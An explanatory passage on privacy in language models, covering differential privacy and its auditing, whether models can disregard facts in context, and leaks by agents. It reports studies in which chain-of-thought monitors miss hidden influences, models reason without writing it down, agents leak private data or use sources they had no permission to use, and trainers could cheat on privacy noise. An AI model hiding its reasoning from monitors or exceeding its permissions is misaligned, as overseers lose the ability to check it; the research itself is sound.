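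Removal may not prevent every output the lawyer fears. A model that was never trained on a person's medical records may still infer their illness from its training data about similar people and from details in the prompt. Likewise, a retrained model might estimate the purchase price from public accounts and comparable deals. If the estimate happened to be right, the rival bidder would learn the price even though the provider had kept its promise.

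To stop that, the provider would also need suppression, which can conflict with deletion because, as Bogen and colleagues note, a company may have to keep the information it wants to block. For example, a filter that catches the exact purchase price in a model's answers needs some record of that price for comparison.

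## Can training come with a mathematical limit on what is kept?

Unlearning is meant to repair a model after it has learned too much. A provider could avoid much of that work by limiting how much any one document can change the weights during training. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined in 2006, is the standard way to state such a limit and prove that a training method stays within it.

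### What ε and δ mean

The definition compares two worlds again. Let D be a set of training data, D′ the same set with one item added or removed, and M a training procedure that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

    Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Leaving δ aside, this is the same e^ε limit as in pan-privacy, applied to the finished model. It covers every attack on the model, including ones nobody has invented yet.

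The number ε, often called the privacy budget, limits what an observer can learn. Suppose a rival bidder thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a provider trained on the merger agreement. Studying the model can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, so the rival's estimate can rise to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The table also shows the limit for someone whose initial estimate is 1 percent.

| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
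|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

The number δ allows for rare outcomes in which this limit fails. A program that published each document in full with probability δ, and otherwise ignored it, would satisfy the definition, so designers make δ very small.

Summarizing a method's privacy with a single pair of numbers, ε and δ, can make it look less private than it is. In *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, Kulynych considers a method that adds bell-curve noise and satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001. Those two numbers guarantee only that an attacker will guess wrongly at least about 12 percent of the time, but the best possible attack on this method is wrong about 40 percent of the time.

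No useful model can have both numbers at zero. If both were zero, removing one item from the training data would not change the probabilities, and neither would removing the next, so training on all the data would give the same probabilities as training on none.

### Clipping and noise

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It draws each batch at random and computes a separate gradient for every example so that it can limit the size of each one. Ordinary training needs only the batch's average gradient.

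The computer then clips the gradients, shrinking any that is longer than a chosen limit C to length C without changing its direction. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). An example from the merger agreement can now change the batch's total gradient by at most C, however strange the agreement is.

Next, the computer adds random noise to the total, drawn separately for each weight from a bell curve with standard deviation σ × C:

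    new weights = old weights − step size × (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / batch size

The noise can hide the change one example makes to the model, but changes in the same direction add up across examples while the noise stays the same size. The model can therefore learn grammar from millions of documents without learning much from any one of them. This is also why private training needs very large batches.

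Every training step reveals a little, so the trainer tracks the total privacy loss and stops before it exceeds the budget. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) gives an approximation in which one measure of the loss grows in proportion to the number of steps × q² / σ², where q is the chance that an example enters a given batch. Doubling the number of steps doubles this loss, while halving q cuts it to a quarter.

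### One secret in many documents

A guarantee also needs a unit, which is the piece of training data whose presence or absence it hides. The unit could be a sequence of 1,024 tokens, a whole document, or everything one person contributed.

Suppose the guarantee is ε = 2 per sequence and the purchase price appears in one sequence of each of the lawyer's twenty drafts. Removing the price from the training data means removing twenty sequences, and each one multiplies the limit by e². Two sequences already raise the highest certainty from 88 to 98 percent. With twenty, the factor is e^40, more than 10¹⁷, which is no limit in practice. The real leak may be much smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out a large one.

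Protecting all of one user's data as a unit would cover all twenty drafts if they came from the same account, but not copies that the client, the bank and the other side's lawyers sent from their own accounts. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses both kinds of unit, protecting users in a collection of Enron emails and single examples in a collection of mathematical web pages.

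### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model. It was then the largest open model whose developers had used differential privacy throughout its main training. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report, gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers' sampling could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit.

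Sinha and McKenna (2025), in an announcement also titled *VaultGemma*, say that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model essentially doesn't know it. The training settings support this, although ε = 2 alone would allow someone guessing whether a sequence was in the data, starting from even odds, to become 88 percent certain. The 13 trillion tokens make about 13 billion sequences, so each sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any given batch. With σ = 0.61 and 100,000 steps, a formula in Steinke and colleagues' paper implies that the guesser would be right only about 51 percent of the time. This is an estimate, because VaultGemma's sampling differs slightly from the kind the formula assumes.

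The developers also ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages. They found no exact matches, and no near matches with up to a tenth of the text changed. Every earlier Gemma model they compared had memorized a detectable amount. Finding no matches in about a million passages implies, with 95 percent confidence, that this test would succeed on fewer than about three in a million passages like those sampled.

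This protection reduced the model's abilities considerably. The table compares its scores, in percent, with those of two models trained without differential privacy: Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size with a newer design, and GPT-2 1.5B, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
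| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, recalling facts | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Some of the gap comes from VaultGemma using the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2, rather than from privacy. But a large loss in recalling facts is to be expected, since many facts appear in only a few sequences.

Training also took a lot of computation for such a small model. Each batch held about 518,000 sequences, so the full run processed about 53 trillion tokens, going through the data roughly four times.

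### Private models in 2026

No larger successor to VaultGemma seems to have appeared. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, September 2026) still used it as the example of a model with private pretraining. Much of the practical work now concerns private fine-tuning, which *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents as a way for companies to adapt models to their own confidential data.

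Private fine-tuning takes far less computation, but it protects only the data added at that stage. The *VaultGemma* report warns that calling such a model "private" can give a false sense of security, because the original model may already have memorized sensitive text. Private fine-tuning could still be enough for the lawyer if the provider uses customers' conversations only in fine-tuning, because the guarantee would then cover them.

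Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning also produces less accurate models than ordinary fine-tuning. They trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles that included new ones about AI, then used it to generate articles on the same topics. Without differential privacy, the source articles supported 37.7 percent of the model's claims. The share fell to 33.8 percent at ε = 16 and 31.6 percent at ε = 8, compared with 32.9 percent before any fine-tuning. The private models generated false statements about what they had failed to learn, rather than leaving it out. A model trained this way on the merger agreement might generate the wrong price with no sign of doubt.

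Choosing better public data can recover some of the lost ability. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* chose the public texts that a 355-million-parameter model learned from before private fine-tuning on the Enron emails. At ε = 1, this lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 13 percent compared with an even mixture of the public texts.

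### Testing the claim with coin tosses

A company could announce ε = 2 and get the calculation wrong, or leave out the noise. Older audits compared hundreds of models trained with and without a chosen example, which is impractical for a large model. Steinke and colleagues showed how to audit a model with one training run.

The auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a coin to decide whether each one goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores how strongly the model seems to have learned each canary, guesses that the highest-scoring ones were included and the lowest-scoring ones left out, and skips the rest. If the claimed ε is true, on average at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the guesses can be right, apart from a small correction for δ.

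For ε = 2 and 1,000 guesses, at most about 881 would be correct on average. Luck could raise the number somewhat, but by Steinke and colleagues' formula, 920 or more correct guesses would refute the claim with 95 percent confidence.

They tried this on an image classifier with 5,000 canaries. For proven limits on ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audits showed true values of at least 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. These results required an auditor who could see the weights at every step and insert artificial gradients. Auditors who could only add ordinary images and inspect the finished model got much weaker results, especially when the training set also contained many other images.

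Later work has tried to learn more from a single run. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a version in which the trainer includes one randomly chosen canary from each set and the auditor guesses which one, much like the lawyer's draw from 1,000 strings. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) improves canary design. But *UniAud* (2025) notes that one-run audits trade some power for speed, especially when they use many canaries.

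*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) audits a model after its release, without planting anything in its training data. It compares data known to be in the training set with data known to be outside it. The paper likens this to an observational study rather than a randomized trial, so the auditor has to correct for other differences between the two groups.

These audits can refute a claimed guarantee but can't confirm it, because they find only a lower limit on ε. A result of ε ≥ 1.8 is consistent with a true value of 2 or 20, since a better attack might have made more correct guesses. Even in an artificial example where Steinke and colleagues knew the true value was 4.38, their audit could show only that it was at least 2.675.

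### Proving that the noise was there

Errors in software for private training are common. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing such software from the inside. The method found 13 bugs in 11 open-source libraries, according to USENIX's page for a talk on the work.

A trainer also has a reason to cheat, because noise makes the model worse. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists ways to cheat, such as weakening the clipping, reducing the noise or applying the method to only some of the training steps. A trainer could also use predictable noise. Anyone who can predict the noise can subtract it, even if it looks random to everyone else.

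A convincing proof must therefore show that the trainer drew its batches as promised, clipped every gradient, and added fresh noise of the right size that nobody could predict or choose. Zero-knowledge proofs can show this in principle, but Ge and colleagues say the proofs can make training more than a thousand times slower, even for a model with 10 million parameters.

Their own design uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the main processor to supervise ordinary graphics processors. The graphics processors compute and clip the gradients. The TEE generates the noise, updates the weights and repeats a random sample of the graphics processors' calculations to check them. This added 4.4 to 14.9 percent to the training time for language models, whereas training entirely inside the TEE took at least eight times as long.

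Like any audit that repeats only a sample of the training, these checks catch frequent cheating but can miss rare cheating. In Ge and colleagues' experiments, cheating in fewer than 50 steps brought little benefit and no measurable extra leakage. But they tested only attacks meant to improve the model. A trainer who wanted to preserve one particular document might need to cheat in only a few steps.

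Google uses a related system for the models behind Gboard, its Android keyboard. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. Each phone encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it, after checking that the list is in a public log. A key service running in a TEE then releases the decryption keys only to those programs, which also run in TEEs. Outsiders can read the programs and check how they clip the data and add noise.

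The system also has to handle restarts after crashes. If a program could repeat a completed round of training with fresh noise, the operator could average the two results and cancel out some of the noise. The key service therefore prevents a program from restarting from before its last published result.

Google reports that its keyboard models now train faster, are more accurate and use smaller privacy budgets. The guarantee still depends on the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known weaknesses.

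### What the guarantee leaves out

Privacy losses add up across models. If a provider trains this year's model on the merger agreement with ε = 2 and next year's with another ε = 2, the combined limit for someone who can study both models is 4, which allows 98 percent certainty. A company that retrains every few hours would have to add up the losses from every run that used the same data.

The guarantee also covers only what training releases, not logs, backups or the training set itself. Private training may require the provider to keep the training set for longer. VaultGemma's developers had to keep their data available throughout training, because any sequence could enter any batch.

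The guarantee also does not cover text given to a model after training. If the lawyer pastes the merger agreement into a prompt, a model with perfectly private weights can still repeat the purchase price, because the price is in its context.

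## Can a model disregard something it has just read?

When a model has to see a fact that it shouldn't act on, people often instruct it to ignore that fact. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans, and one applicant has mentioned a cancer diagnosis. The bank prompts the model to ignore medical information and consider only income and debts. Even if the service stores nothing afterwards, the model could use the diagnosis during the session.

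The instruction adds text to the context but leaves the diagnosis there, where every token of the decision can still attend to it. Training may have made the model likely to give the diagnosis less weight after such an instruction, but nothing in the calculation forces that weight to zero. Noninterference would require the chance of approval to be the same whatever the diagnosis was. The bank could guarantee that by deleting the diagnosis before running the model, provided nothing else in the file hinted at it.

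### Running the decision again

A human loan officer can't un-read a diagnosis to find out what they would have decided without it. With a model, the bank can start a new session and leave it out. A full test uses three versions of the file, identical except for one sentence:

    A: "I was treated for cancer last year."
    B: (no sentence)
    C: "I was treated for a broken wrist last year."

Because the model chooses its words partly at random, the bank runs each version many times, always in a new session, and compares the shares of approvals. If the model disregards the sentence, the three shares should differ only by chance. If it instead approves B 70 percent of the time, and A and C 62 percent each, then any mention of medical treatment seems to lower the applicant's chances. The bank needs version C to see this, because A and B alone would suggest that the cancer made the difference.

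*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes similar variations, including negated and irrelevant statements. In one comparison, an irrelevant survey result affected Llama 3.3 70B's moral choices more than a relevant one did.

To learn about its decisions in general, the bank needs many files. Suppose it takes 200 and runs versions A and B of each once. In 160 pairs the decisions agree. In the other 40, one version is approved and the other isn't, and only these pairs show the direction of any effect. If the diagnosis has no effect, each of the 40 is equally likely to favor A or B. If B is approved in 28 and A in 12, the bank has fairly good evidence that the diagnosis hurts applicants, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 1.7 percent of the time. The estimated drop in the approval rate is (28 − 12) / 200,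 or 8 percentage points.

The smallest split that would meet the usual 5 percent standard is 27 to 13, a difference of 7 points. Luck can also hide a real effect. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, calculate that if a fifth of the pairs disagree, 200 pairs give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 8.9 points. The same test would miss a 3-point effect more than four times out of five. With 1,600 pairs, the detectable effect falls to 3.1 points, and detecting a 1-point effect would take about 16,000 pairs. Even if the 40 disagreeing pairs in a set of 200 split 20 to 20, the result would be consistent with a true effect of about 6 points in either direction.

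Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission files, using up to 2,500 pairs per test, and found effects of 1.5 to 6 points. In one pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the application that described him as Caucasian, citing possible fraud and an income inconsistent with his job. It approved the one that described him as African American, citing the same income as strong.

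An even split can also hide effects that cancel out, for example if the diagnosis causes 20 rejections and 20 approvals. To check for this, the bank can run version B twice for each file. If the two runs of B differ on 5 percent of files, but A and B differ on 20 percent, the diagnosis is changing individual decisions even though the averages match.

### How well instructions work

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared models told to disregard a fact with models that never saw it. The study used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. It measured how far each answer was from the same model's answer when the prompt left out both. The unit is the logarithm of the odds of "yes", so a distance of 1 means the odds differ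 by a factor of about 2.7.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Request to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A censored copy in the same session, with a request to consider only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

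Every instruction moved the answers further from those of a truly blind model, partly because the instructions changed how readily the models said yes to anyone. But they also reduced the average differences between groups, and with the censored copy no significant difference remained. A bank that checked only group averages might therefore think it had solved the problem, even though individual decisions had moved further from a blind model's.

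Both of those models are fairly old, but newer ones are also easily influenced by what they read. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, gave eight models 24 everyday workplace decisions, each with a more cautious and a less cautious option. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option about half the time when given only the decision, but less than 1 percent of the time after reading an account of problems such as defects and delays. For Claude Opus 4.7, reading about things going well raised the figure from 41 to 83 percent. Both models ran with their reasoning switched off.

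A second experiment used tasks with a correct answer, which avoids the objection that reading about failures is a fair reason to be careful. Five open models had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Reviews of irrelevant features, such as packaging, more than doubled the probability of a wrong choice. When the review was about the wrong product, that probability rose by 19 percentage points if the review was positive and by 17 if it was negative. The models were mostly responding to the mention of the product, whatever the review said about it.

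Zheng and colleagues also tried reminding the models to evaluate the passages critically. This reduced the effect of bad news by about 37 percent but not the effect of good news. Some of the improvement was illusory, because the reminder also made the models more cautious when there was no passage.

Numbers can have a similar influence. If the lawyer asks a model to estimate the target company's value while ignoring the price in the merger agreement, the estimate may still drift toward that price, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, found mostly positive anchoring effects, of widely varying size, in six open models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models with low confidence in an answer remain susceptible even when they are accurate, which is a concern when estimating something as uncertain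 as a company's value.

More reasoning may not reduce anchoring. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) found that a reasoning model was less susceptible to anchoring in simulated price negotiations. But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which covers seven models, found that no amount of extra reasoning reduced it. An instruction to restate every number before answering lowered anchoring slightly on all five test items, but the result fell just short of statistical significance.

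### What a model's explanation leaves out

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so the bank might check whether it mentions the diagnosis. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far such text can be trusted. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed the model's answer, checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

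Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and got higher rates of acknowledgment, from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent this time, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. These percentages depend heavily on the test, but no model acknowledged every hint that changed its answer.

Final answers are even less informative. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which these models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 percent, words related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer, and in 11.8 percent they appeared in neither. A customer who saw only the answers would have missed about two-thirds of the cases.

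Telling a model to ignore a fact can make its use of that fact harder to detect. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave seven reasoning models everyday choices with an irrelevant aside, such as a remark that people had criticized one airline's labor practices. When the aside changed a model's choice, a second model reading the chain of thought detected its influence only 16 percent of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to focus on practical factors such as price and timing, the aside changed choices almost as often, but detection fell to 5 percent. In a similar test with hiring ratings, detection fell from 46 to 9 percent. A bank that added such an instruction and then read the model's explanations could easily conclude, wrongly, that the instruction had worked.

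Where a fact comes from also affects how often models acknowledge using it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, information about a user's preferences, such as political views. When the models' answers followed those preferences, all 15 acknowledged this less often if the information had come from a tool rather than the user's message. They also did so less often if they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails.

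A model's use of a fact is easier to detect when it takes several steps of reasoning, because the model usually has to write them down. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found that this generally held across 11 models. Duzan and Stickland saw a weaker version of the effect when they replaced the aside with a chain of linked facts, which raised detection from 12 to 51 percent. But a model can use a diagnosis without working through such steps, and some models can do a fair amount of reasoning without writing it down. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), adding meaningless filler text before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on an arithmetic test from 61.7 to 91.7 percent.

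### Looking for the fact inside the model

Since explanations are unreliable, an auditor with access to the weights might look at the model's activations instead. Auditors usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognize a concept from activations. A probe could probably detect the diagnosis in the loan model, but that would show only that the model had represented what it read.

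A tiny network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) makes the problem clear. It takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three internal values:

    first = i + j
    second = i + j + k
    third = k
    output = second

With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the internal values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the third value reads k perfectly, although the output never uses that value. If an auditor erases the third value, the output is still 9. This test can wrongly suggest that the output doesn't depend on k, which reaches it through the second value.

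The same thing happens in real models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that many of the features a probe relied on had no effect on a model's true-or-false answers when altered. A better test removes the information and measures whether behavior changes, an approach that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) traces to Yanai Elazar and colleagues. If the decision changes, that is evidence that the model used the information, provided the removal didn't damage anything else. If it doesn't change, the model may have kept the diagnosis in another form or layer, like k in the second value.

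Failing to find the fact is also weak evidence, because one tool can miss what another detects. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), probes identified a hidden concept almost perfectly in some settings where a method that translates activations into likely words didn't rank the concept highly. For now, rerunning the decision without the diagnosis is simpler and more convincing than any of these methods, and it doesn't require access to the weights.

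### Mock jurors

Judges have long told jurors to ignore inadmissible evidence they have heard. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. The inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it supported, and the judge's instruction did not effectively eliminate its influence.

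Interventions stronger than the standard instruction may have more effect. *Can jurors disregard inadmissible evidence* describes an experiment with four groups of mock jurors. One group never heard the evidence. The other three heard it, either without objection, with the standard instruction to disregard it, or with that instruction and four further interventions. The last group convicted significantly less often than the comparison groups. However, jurors who disregard the evidence should convict as often as the group that never heard it, so a lower rate would mean they had overcorrected.

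Models can overcorrect too. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 disputes between a user and another person, and it tended to side with the user. When they told it not to, it became significantly biased against the user. Jurors and language models work very differently, so similar results don't imply a similar cause. Anyone can also start a new copy of a model that has never seen the fact, whereas a court can't make a juror forget it.

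### Giving the decision to a fresh instance

Christian and Mazor let both models send a prompt to a new copy of themselves and read its answer. When the copy received a properly censored version of the case, the original model mostly adopted the copy's decision. The final answers were closer to truly blind ones than those produced with any instruction, and the significant racial and gender biases disappeared.

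The original model could still overrule the copy. In the disputes, GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83 percent of the time when the verdict favored the user and 76 percent when it didn't. The bank should therefore take its decision directly from the fresh copy and not let the model that read the diagnosis review that decision.

Deciding what to send the fresh instance is harder. When the models were told to ignore race and gender and wrote the censored version themselves, GPT-4.1 never stated either, but a third of its messages contained gendered pronouns, as did 78 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's.

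A fact can also pass through a summary without any such obvious clue. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it, and had them write a story. A second model then had to pick which of two stories went with a given word. It picked correctly up to 79 percent of the time, although no story contained its secret word. When the secret word was "lighthouse", one story was about an old man polishing a great lens at the top of a spiral staircase.

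Stricter instructions mostly reversed the effect. When told to avoid anything associated with the word, most models wrote stories so unrelated to it that the guesser usually picked the wrong one. With GPT-5.4, the guesser was right only 8.8 percent of the time, so someone who always chose the other story would have been right 91 percent of the time.

Short jokes leaked nothing, and essays leaked much less than stories for most models, so a short summary in a fixed format should be safer than free prose. But very little information can change a yes-or-no loan decision. A model that has read about the cancer might write that the applicant is "currently employed" instead of "in stable employment", and the fresh instance could treat the two phrases differently.

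Zheng and colleagues suggest giving the fresh instance only the decision criteria, the relevant facts and their sources, though they haven't tested this. The bank could go further and replace the summary with a form that has boxes for income, debts and years in the current job. It could then fill in the form from versions A, B and C of each file and compare the results. If the entries are identical and the fresh instance receives nothing else, its decision can't depend on which version the first model read. Checking whether the entries match is much easier than checking for a small difference in approval rates.

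Even then, a correct entry can reflect the applicant's illness. If the applicant left a job for treatment and started a new one six months ago, the entry for years in the current job will be low because of the illness, and the bank has to decide whether it needs that entry.

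## Do AI agents keep confidences and forget on request?

A bank can remove a diagnosis from a loan file because the loan decision doesn't need it. Removal is harder with an agent, which may need a fact for one task but not the next. If an agent books a patient's medical appointment and then orders them shampoo, it should give their date of birth to the clinic but not to the shop.

### Who should learn what

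In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. Under this theory, sharing information is proper if it follows the norms of the setting. Those norms depend on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A clinic may ask for a patient's date of birth to find a medical record, but if it then sells the date to an advertiser, it breaks the terms on which the patient gave it.

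An agent therefore needs more than a list of "private" facts to decide what to withhold. Researchers test this by giving an agent personal information and a task, marking which facts the task requires, and counting how often the agent reveals the others.

### Leaks without an attacker

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) ran 246 such tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. In one task, the agent had to use a chat between coworkers to comment on a proposed code change. The chat also mentioned that a colleague, Rachel, would soon be away. The agent approved the change and included Rachel's absence in its public comment, although nobody had tried to trick it.

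The table shows how often agents leaked an irrelevant sensitive fact and how often they completed the task. The privacy instructions listed the kinds of information to withhold and gave worked examples.

| Model | Leaked | Leaked, with instructions | Completed | Completed, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
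| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

The instructions reduced leaks in every model, but also slightly reduced the number of completed tasks. Most of the improvement came from forum posts. Of the 96 tasks that involved writing a post, the number in which at least one model leaked something fell from 89 to 18. Of the 20 that involved commenting on GitLab, it rose from 10 to 11.

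Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models whether it would be acceptable to share each fact. They conclude that models look more careful when asked than they are in practice, but the column they use for comparison appears to repeat task-completion rates instead of giving privacy scores. The actual privacy scores support their conclusion for GPT-4o, which scored 91.5 percent when asked and 63.8 percent when doing tasks, but not for the two Llama models, which did better when doing tasks than when asked.

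These models are old now, but newer ones don't reliably do better. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 agents that operate a computer, in scenarios built around three ways of breaking contextual integrity. Twelve leaked in more than half of their scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 96.6 percent of its tasks and leaked in 98.3 percent of the scenarios it engaged with. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 81.2 percent and leaked in 14.0 percent. The gap between these two models is too large to dismiss, although everyday leak rates are probably lower because the researchers designed the scenarios to expose such failures.

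In conversations between pairs of agents, *Loose Lips* (2026) found that models that completed more of the task tended to leak more. But Claude Opus 4.7's results suggest that a capable agent can leak at a far lower rate than Gemini.

### Small leaks add up

An assistant with a long memory has many chances to disclose the same fact. For *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented ten people with about 147 recorded facts each and had models write messages on their behalf, such as a loan application or a letter to a landlord. Because people disagree about what is proper to share, the researchers had GPT-5 judge each fact as three kinds of people would, ranging from very private to unconcerned about privacy, and scored only the facts on which all three judgments agreed.

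A fact counted as leaked if it appeared in at least one message where it didn't belong. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1 percent of the facts after one task and 9.6 percent after 40 tasks. When the researchers ran every task five times, it leaked 25.1 percent. We would expect this increase from simple probability, because a fact with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in any one message has an 18 percent chance of appearing at least once in 200 messages.

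Some of the leaks were serious. One message disclosed to a landlord that the tenant's nursing license had been suspended, and another gave an employer's benefits office the case number of a divorce. Models often picked the right subject but included too much detail. For example, GPT-5 gave a financial aid office most of the financial facts the office needed, but also included unnecessary ones.

Over five runs, GPT-4o had the lowest leak rate, 14.8 percent, but conveyed only 44 percent of the facts its tasks required. Qwen-3 32B conveyed 58 percent and leaked 69.1 percent. When told to include the absolute minimum, GPT-5 wrote less, so it leaked less but also conveyed fewer of the required facts. Letting a model reason first worked better, though the study tested this only by comparing two versions of Qwen-3 30B. The reasoning version leaked less and conveyed about as much of what was needed.

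*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) notes that many of this dataset's memories make sense only together and that much of the released data has no labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. The scoring also missed hints and partial disclosures because it counted a fact only if a message stated it completely.

### Secrets in the reasoning

A model can also keep a fact out of its answer but write it in its chain of thought, where a provider's logs may preserve it. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) told eight reasoning models to replace personal details with placeholders in their chains of thought. The models used a placeholder in at most 5.4 percent of their chains of thought and wrote out at least one real detail in 19 to 78 percent.

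Making three of the models reason for longer improved the discretion of their answers by about 10 percentage points, but their reasoning revealed private facts about 12 points more often. Reasoning can also spill into the answer. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 concluded that a restaurant didn't need the user's age and refused to give it, but then continued reasoning in the answer and included the age.

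Models still exposed protected information in November 2026. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) gave models protected records about other people. Protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 3 to 49 percent of complete replies, depending on the model. Telling the models not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference. Switching on reasoning reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers with leaks from 55 to 42 percent, but 65 percent of its replies then exposed a record in the reasoning, the answer or both.

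A model's answer can depend on a secret even if it never mentions it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a number to protect. All eight refused every direct request for it, but for most of them, a program trained on the model's behavior could work out short numbers from its replies to ordinary, unrelated requests. The researchers think the model avoids the number it is protecting, which leaves a pattern in its replies. On Claude Opus 4.6, the leak was much worse with a long confidentiality policy than with a one-line instruction.

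The attack needs a clearly designated secret of known length, so it would not recover an arbitrary remark from someone's medical history. But tests like AgentDAM and CIMemories check for facts a reader could find in the text, so they would count these replies as safe.

### Checking at the exit

*GapLeak* (2026) tested agents on manipulated websites. Instructions to use as little data as possible only partly reduced disclosure, and agents completed fewer tasks. When agents lacked information, they looked for it in sources they could access but had no permission to use.

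Information-flow control moves the decision into ordinary software outside the model. The software first labels each piece of data with the people who may receive it. When the agent combines several pieces, the software allows the result to go only to recipients that all the pieces have in common:

    date of birth               may go to: patient, clinic
    home address                may go to: patient, clinic, shop
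    anything made from both     may go to: patient, clinic

The software then checks the label whenever data is about to leave, for instance in an email or a web form. If the shop isn't on the list, the software blocks the message or asks the patient. Persuasive text can't change the outcome, because the check depends only on the label and the recipient. CORDE uses similar labels to make sure that a ledger records each disclosure, rather than to decide whether to allow it.

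Language models make the second step difficult. Every token a model writes can depend on everything in its context, so the safe rule is to treat its output as containing everything the model has read. Under this rule, once the agent has read the date of birth, it can't send the shop anything, even an order for shampoo.

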